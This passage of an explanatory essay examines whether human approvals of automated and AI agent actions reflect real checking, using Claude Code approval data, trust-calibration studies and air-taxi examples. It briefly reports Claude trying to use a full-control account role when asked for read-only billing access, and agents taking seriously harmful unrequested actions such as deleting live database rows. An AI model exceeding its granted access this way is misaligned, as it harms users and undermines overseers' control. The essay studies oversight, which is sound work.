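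Reviewing the plan can also raise the approval rate for the commands that follow. A developer might send back two plans, accept the third, and then approve all 50 commands needed to carry it out. Many of those commands may be acceptable because the developer corrected the plan first. But a command can still go beyond a good plan. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked fine to a reviewer, but an automated check stopped the attempt.

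The approval rate also omits every command that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Suppose one developer answers 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, while another lets 900 commands run automatically and refuses 10 of the remaining 100. The second developer has the lower approval rate, 90% against 97%, and might seem more careful to someone who saw only the prompts, despite being asked about only a tenth as many commands.

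Records of harm can provide some information about what checks missed. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had flagged for review in May and June 2026, and used an AI model to rate the severity of any harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% when an automated check reviewed the commands.

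This comparison includes only flagged sessions, so it has some of the weaknesses of a crash file. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so either mode could have the higher overall rate of harmful sessions. For example, if the software flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three automated sessions in 1,000, these percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions per million under manual approval and 72 under the automated check. Developers may also have preferred manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems. Even in a manual session, one of the user's own rules may have let a harmful command run without anyone approving it at the time.

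### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users can supervise an agent by approving its commands one at a time, or by watching it work and interrupting. A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that people approved individual commands less and interrupted more as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%.

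Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who has to approve every command can stop Claude by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude proceed and steps in when something goes wrong. Someone who counted only manual approvals would conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising, when some may be supervising more effectively. Approving 200 commands at two seconds each could easily catch fewer errors than letting them run, then reading the finished code and testing it. Most of that reading and testing would be missing from the approval log.

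However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it may seem. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the tool, and they may have worked differently from the start. The study would need to follow the same people over time to show that experience changed them.

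Interrupting also protects users less well against some errors. A developer asked to approve a command that deletes a database can refuse and keep the data, but may be too late if they only see the command once it is running. Interrupting works only if somebody is watching. The typical work step lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow, but the longest steps recorded in January 2026 lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who automatically approves changes to files under version control may be supervising sensibly, because those changes can be undone. The same setting would be much more dangerous on a live server, even if the user interrupted just as often.

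### How long an answer takes

Systems that record each answer can usually also record when it was given. If a prompt contains 60 words and the fastest readers in a company read six words a second, reading the whole prompt takes at least ten seconds. A user who approves it after one second has not read it all.

A company can use approval times to put an upper limit on checking. Suppose reading a prompt in full takes at least ten seconds. If 70% of a user's approvals take less than that, the user has read at most 30% of the prompts in full. If reading a prompt in full is the only way to check it, v is at most 30%.

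The limit fails if the user could have checked without reading the whole prompt. The pilot who had been watching the river could answer a GPS warning in half a second. A developer may recognise a test command after approving it 40 times, or may have watched Claude write a script and already know what it does. The company would also have to measure from when the text became visible and base the minimum on its fastest readers, or it would wrongly conclude that some people hadn't read everything. Quick refusals need a different standard, because one alarming word can be enough to justify refusing.

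A long response time does not show that the user checked. A developer who approves a command after four minutes may have studied it or may have been answering the phone. If a company rewarded slower approvals, some users would soon delay their clicks without checking the command.

Comparing a user's response times with one another may reveal more than applying a single cut-off. In the Berlin experiments, people who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on the readings when it appeared. A developer who takes two seconds over every prompt, whether it contains three words or 60, is probably not reading the long ones. Someone who takes longer over longer prompts probably is reading them, but may still not understand what the command would do.

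Drivers in the IIHS study responded to reminders faster as they became less attentive, because they could satisfy the sensor without looking at the road. A quick response can therefore make an inattentive driver look attentive. Euro NCAP's two-second minimum makes it harder to respond without paying attention, since a 0.2-second glance doesn't reset the count. But the driver in Philadelphia, whose monitor recorded five seconds of looking ahead, would still have met that minimum.

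## Systems that act on an estimate of the user's checking

A car's driver monitor issues a warning when it classifies the driver as inattentive, even though the classification may be wrong. Researchers have built similar systems for people who decide whether to leave each task to a machine. Most estimate whether someone relies on the machine too much or too little, which is easier to infer from their choices than whether they checked anything.

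### Warning people who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, wanted to detect over-trust without a questionnaire. Their method uses three probabilities. P_auto is the probability that the machine does a task correctly, P_man is the probability that the person does it correctly by hand, and P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto. A person over-trusts the machine if they believe it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse:

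P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Here P̂_man is the person's estimate of their own ability. Nobody can observe the beliefs in the first half of this condition, so Okamura and Yamada infer them from behaviour, assuming that someone who leaves a task to the machine expects it to do better. Their software warns a person who chooses the machine while it is the weaker of the two and who also did so in at least one of the previous two choices.

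They tested this rule on people who flew a simulated drone over roads to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could leave the inspection to the drone or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50%. People who examined the photographs themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time. The screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

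Participants who received no warnings did 15% of inspections by hand before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who received the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share done by hand rose from 17% to 63%. A red warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had smaller effects.

During the storm, the group with the written message got 72% of inspections right, compared with 60% for the group without warnings. The differences in accuracy among the five groups were not statistically significant, but this one is close to what the participants' choices would produce. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone is right half the time, overall accuracy should be about 58% when people do 22% of inspections by hand, as the group without warnings did. It should be about 73% when they do 63% by hand, as the group with the message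 did. The message probably improved accuracy, but the groups were too small to establish this. Okamura and Yamada also analysed only 116 of their 194 participants, because the others did not inspect enough checkpoints in time. This left groups of 18 to 29 people, which may have differed in more than their warnings.

The rule works only if the software can detect when it is less accurate than the user. The experimenters had set the drone's accuracy, so they knew when it was less accurate. If the air taxi's software wrongly flags a working GPS as faulty, it has no indication that it is wrong, so the rule would produce no warning when the pilot most needs one.

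The rule also detects reliance on the drone rather than a failure to check its result. Participants who chose an automatic inspection saw the drone's result beside the photograph for three seconds, so they could still look for potholes. Some participants may have chosen the drone to save time, since Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15. The researchers suggest adjusting P_man for how much the person wants to do the task by hand, but a designer would have to measure that too.

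A user who disliked the warnings could avoid them by choosing "manual" for two tasks in every three and rushing through those. Nothing in the experiment rewarded this, and participants' manual inspections remained accurate. But if a company counted warnings against its employees, some would soon work out how to avoid them. It would do better to use the warnings only to help employees as they choose, and to judge the warnings' effect by how many errors get through, which it could measure by planting faults.

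Participants without warnings hardly responded to the reliability indicator, though it was on the screen throughout, which suggests that constant warnings would not remove the need for a detection rule. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, looked for a better way to choose when to warn people. They object that the earlier rule counts only how often a person chooses wrongly and ignores which tasks that person has seen the machine fail at. A pilot who has seen the software fail between tall buildings may already be careful there and need a warning only over open ground.

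One system predicts how likely a person is to hand the next task to an AI, with and without a display of the AI's confidence, and compares each prediction with the AI's actual chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of success, and the person has a 70% chance of handing over the task without the display and a 30% chance with it. The display would reduce the mismatch from 50 percentage points to 10, so the system should show it.

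Fukuchi and Yamada trained the software on the choices of 151 people who were reading distorted letters with an AI's help, and it predicted about 82% of choices correctly. They then tested the software on 52 other people. When it chose which displays to omit, people decided about as well with fewer displays. In the earlier data, where displays were omitted at random, decisions got worse. As with the drone, the method needs a good estimate of the machine's chance of success on each task.

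### Asking people, or watching them instead

A system could also ask people how much they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had participants rate their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10 after every question. Doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and other participants answered science questions. Before each rating, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice and learned whether it was right.

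These trust ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI list reasons why it might be wrong whenever a rating exceeded 8, and reasons why it might be right whenever a rating was below 5. The first change led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and the second led them to reject fewer correct ones. Listing reasons the AI might be wrong with every answer was less effective, perhaps because people stopped considering them closely.

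In the science task, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, although the wait gave them no new information. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures which force people to think often make a system less usable and less satisfying. A ten-second wait would barely delay a doctor with one difficult diagnosis, but a developer who had to wait that long at each of 200 permission prompts would lose more than half an hour.

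But the air taxi's software needed a rating after every warning to determine when to respond. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict high and low trust from the interaction alone, but none of their methods was accurate enough.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a framework for teams such as firefighters who search buildings with robots. They would survey people before a mission and, if time permits, afterwards. They exclude pop-up questions about trust during the mission because these would be unwelcome when the risks are high. They would use such questions only in experiments, to find out which less intrusive measures track trust.

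The framework's candidate measures include how often people intervene, how quickly they decide, how close they stay to the robot, and their heart rate and gaze. In an earlier experiment with 22 participants, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The framework itself is untested, and some of its measures are ambiguous. A quick decision may reflect high trust, but the driver who nudges the wheel to silence a reminder also responds quickly.

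Webb and Hunt would give each robot two models. One estimates how much the robot's teammates trust it, and the other estimates how much the robot can depend on each of them. If the first estimate falls, the robot may try to repair trust, perhaps with an explanation or an apology. In this model, closer monitoring by a person is one sign of falling trust. Trying to repair trust in response to closer monitoring could be a mistake where checking matters. A pilot who starts looking out of the window more often after a GPS fault is probably doing the right thing, and reassurance from the software might persuade them to stop.

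Continuous measurement also invades people's privacy. Heart rate and gaze could reveal an illness, a bad night's sleep or a distracting worry, and an employer could use the data for purposes unrelated to safety. Webb and Hunt would keep a log of actions and trust estimates to analyse after each mission, which makes such use easier. A cockpit camera could instead report only whether the pilot had looked outside in the last 30 seconds and delete the images at once, but investigators would then have less evidence. After the Ford crash in San Antonio, they could time the driver's glances because the car had saved the data. Keeping detailed data only after an incident is a reasonable compromise for most employers, provided the staff agree to it beforehand.

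### Other explanations for the same behaviour

A system may mistake a user's other states of mind for mistrust. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, propose that a robot should first consider whether a person who seems to mistrust it is instead frustrated, angry or distracted. If so, the robot should leave their trust alone, which the paper calls "respecting" it, and avoid adding to their mental load.

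The robot would detect this by comparing a person's behaviour with what its own record predicts. If it has performed well and displayed a message that normally raises trust, but the person still refuses its help, something else may be wrong. Perkins and colleagues have not tested this inference, which could be mistaken if the person has noticed an error that the robot's record doesn't include.

An experiment using an online search-and-rescue game tested whether a robot's messages change people's trust in it. After each of ten rounds, participants decided whether to accept the robot's finds without seeing them. After the third round, a robot that had been performing well displayed a message that it would not be able to identify targets accurately, and the number of participants who trusted it fell from 23 to 13. When a robot that had been performing badly apologised and promised to do better,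 the number rose from 10 to 18. Both messages moved people away from the trust that the robot's performance justified, although participants began to ignore them after about two rounds. A designer who measures only whether a message changes trust could therefore mistake a harmful message for a successful one.

The same caution applies when a system interprets a user's confirmation. A pilot who presses "agree" to a choice of sensor while talking to the control tower may not particularly trust the software, and a warning about over-trust would only take up more of their attention. If the choice can wait, the software should ask again after the conversation has finished.

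A machine's own failures can make its user less trustworthy. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), 54 people moved boxes out of a simulated house with a robot's help. Half of them played a second game in which the robot failed at its work. These participants then trusted and liked the robot less, and were also less trustworthy as teammates, which the researchers define by ability, goodwill and integrity towards the robot. A system that lowered its estimate of a user after such a failure might be recording the effect of its own fault, and demanding more of the user could make the problem worse.

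Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, examines how machines should estimate the trustworthiness of their human teammates. She argues that the relevant qualities depend on the task, so punctuality may be the only one that matters if success just requires arriving on time. A person also has to be willing to do the task, and she found that people's choices often reflected how the rewards compared with the time and effort required. A machine that estimates only a pilot's skill at recognising landmarks will therefore overestimate how likely the pilot is to check when the pilot has little reason to do so.

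Centeio Jorge suggests that machines ask people directly how competent and willing they are. In one of her studies, people wanted robots to consider their willingness, but only when the work was not critical. In urgent work they cared most about efficiency. An airline could therefore ask pilots which checks they expect to have time for before a flight rather than during it.

She also warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy. How often such harm occurs depends partly on how careful people already are. Suppose the software's evidence casts doubt on 90% of skipped checks but also on 40% of real ones, as in the earlier audit of taps on a map. If pilots check 90% of outputs, then out of 100 confirmations the evidence will cast doubt on nine skipped checks and 36 real ones, so four in five of the doubts will be wrong.

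Centeio Jorge defends the proposition that a machine's trust in a person affects the person's trust in the machine. If that is right, repeatedly accusing people of skipping checks they made could damage the team even when nobody is penalized. The software can avoid most of this by describing the output instead of the person. It cannot tell whether a pilot skipped a check or made one that left no trace, so instead of "You did not check" it can display "Position not yet confirmed by a landmark", which is true in either case.

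### What to do with a doubtful "agree"

Suppose the air taxi's software flags GPS and displays a corrected position, and the pilot presses "agree" within half a second. The cockpit camera has recorded no look outside, so the software calculates that the pilot probably didn't check. It could do several things besides accept the answer or issue a warning. Okamura and Yamada tested only warnings, and Webb and Hunt's framework is untested, so the likely drawbacks and failures of these other options have to be inferred from the air taxi example.

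The software could switch sensors but keep the position marked as unconfirmed. This takes none of the pilot's time, and it prevents a later checklist from counting two quick acknowledgements as two checks. But if the mark is only a label on the screen, pilots will probably ignore it, as the drone operators ignored their indicator. The mark would be more useful if the software also acted on it, for example by keeping the aircraft further from buildings. Routes would then be longer, and some landing sites might be out of reach.

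The software could also ask for something the pilot can learn only by looking, such as which of four listed landmarks is directly below. One landmark matches the GPS position, another matches the corrected position, and the other two match neither. Suppose that one of the two positions is right, that pilots who look always identify the landmark, and that the rest choose at random. If 30% of pilots look and the corrected position is wrong 5% of the time, an answer that matches the corrected position lowers the probability that it is wrong to 1.9%. A plain "agree" from the same pilots would lower it only to 3.6%.

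The airline could also use the answers to estimate how often pilots look. A random guess matches neither position half the time, so if 35% of all answers match neither, about 70% are guesses. The airline could learn this without using a camera or accusing any individual pilot.

The question takes several seconds of the pilot's attention each time, so the software should ask it only for warnings that matter. It should also hide the landmarks' names on the map while the pilot answers. Otherwise, a pilot in a hurry would read off the name under the corrected position, and the answer would be no better evidence of checking than "agree". The question also doesn't help a pilot who looks but mistakes one bridge for another.

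With an independent sensor, the system doesn't need to know whether the pilot checked. If a ground radar exposes 80% of position errors and raises no false alarms, then when it agrees with the aircraft's reported position, the odds of an error fall to a fifth of what they were, even if the pilot never checks. The aircraft's operator has to pay for the radar and maintain it. If an added sensor fails to expose an error, it will probably be because it shares that error with the existing sensors. For example, if a camera and the lidar both find the aircraft's position by matching the ground to the same outdated map, the camera would support the wrong position and make everyone more confident in it.

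The software could also limit the next actions to ones the pilot can undo. For example, it might use the corrected position to continue at a safe height but delay the descent until better evidence arrives. Waiting takes time and energy, but it reduces the loss from an error, which can change how much checking is appropriate. In the earlier example of a $2 check, reducing the loss from $500 to $50 would reduce the average saving from $4.50 to 45 cents, so the pilot would no longer have good reason to make the check.

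This fails if nobody discovers the error in time to undo the action. Some actions also cannot wait. An aircraft low on energy has to land somewhere, and even circling between towers is dangerous if its position is wrong.

For those cases the software could pass the question to a second person, such as a controller on the ground. This adds wages and a delay, and the controller cannot look out of the cockpit window. If the controller sees only the software's corrected position and the pilot's "agree", they will probably agree too. Like the second nurse checking a dose, the controller should answer before seeing the first person's response, and should have separate information, such as a radar track. The airline also has to limit the number of cases, because a controller who receives every doubtful confirmation from 50 aircraft will start approving them without checking.

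A system should start with responses that require nothing from the pilot. It can mark the position, consult another sensor and delay the descent even if it has underestimated the pilot's checking. Questions and second opinions take up people's attention, so the system should keep them for decisions where an error would be serious and hard to undo.

### Telling an AI assistant "I have checked this"

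People also claim in conversation that they have checked something. A user might ask an AI assistant to send out a spreadsheet and add, "I have checked the totals." Unless the assistant can see the documents the user compared, its only evidence of the check is the user's statement.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. Claude is meant to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but thinks rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate Claude if it lacked a firm commitment.

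OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If nothing else in the conversation bears on a user's statement "I have checked the totals", it can be unsupported but still true. An assistant that treated every unsupported statement as false would insult users and usually be wrong.

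An assistant has good reason to take adults at their word when they say they have checked a spreadsheet. The user may have compared the totals with a bank statement on paper, which the assistant cannot see. If the spreadsheet is a household budget, the user also bears most of the loss from an error and is entitled to decide how carefully to check. Further questions take time, and a user willing to make a false claim can easily repeat it. If the assistant questions every claim, users may learn to give whatever reply ends the questioning, and those who would have admitted that they hadn't checked may stop doing so.

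The case for caution holds even if users are honest. A user may sincerely say "checked" after reading the spreadsheet through once, or after asking the chatbot how confident it was. Other people may also be harmed by a mistake. If the spreadsheet sets the wages of 200 employees, they have not agreed to rely on a quick glance. And if typing "I have checked this" always made the assistant skip a safeguard, busy users would soon do it out of habit, just as drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

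Both arguments allow the assistant to be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Suppose that 2% of spreadsheets still contain an error after the user says they have checked them, and that one specific question would reveal half of those errors at a cost of 50 cents in the user's time. Asking would catch an error in 1% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $50. The assistant should therefore send the party budget without asking but ask about the payroll, even if the same person says they checked both and is equally honest about each. It can tell the user that it is asking because a payroll error would cost more.

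The choice of question also matters, because a user can answer "Are you sure?" with another "yes". If the assistant asks "What total does the bank statement give for March?", it can compare the answer with the spreadsheet, although the user could copy the figure from the spreadsheet if it is already visible there. If the assistant has access to the bank statement, it should make the comparison itself, which is quicker and implies nothing about the user. In a report to someone else, it should write that the user says the totals match the statement, because writing "the totals are correct" would present the user's claim as its own.

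Some actions justify a fixed rule. Suppose a developer asks the assistant to delete a company's customer database and says that they have checked the backup. The assistant can test whether the backup opens, or move the database somewhere recoverable for 30 days instead of deleting it. If neither is possible, the company could require a second person to open the backup themselves and then approve the deletion. Because this rule applies to every developer, it doesn't depend on judging whether this one is honest, and nobody can avoid it by claiming more convincingly to have checked. It would be a poor rule for deleting a temporary file, because a developer who is told to find a colleague will reasonably conclude that the system wastes their time, and may look for a way to switch it off.
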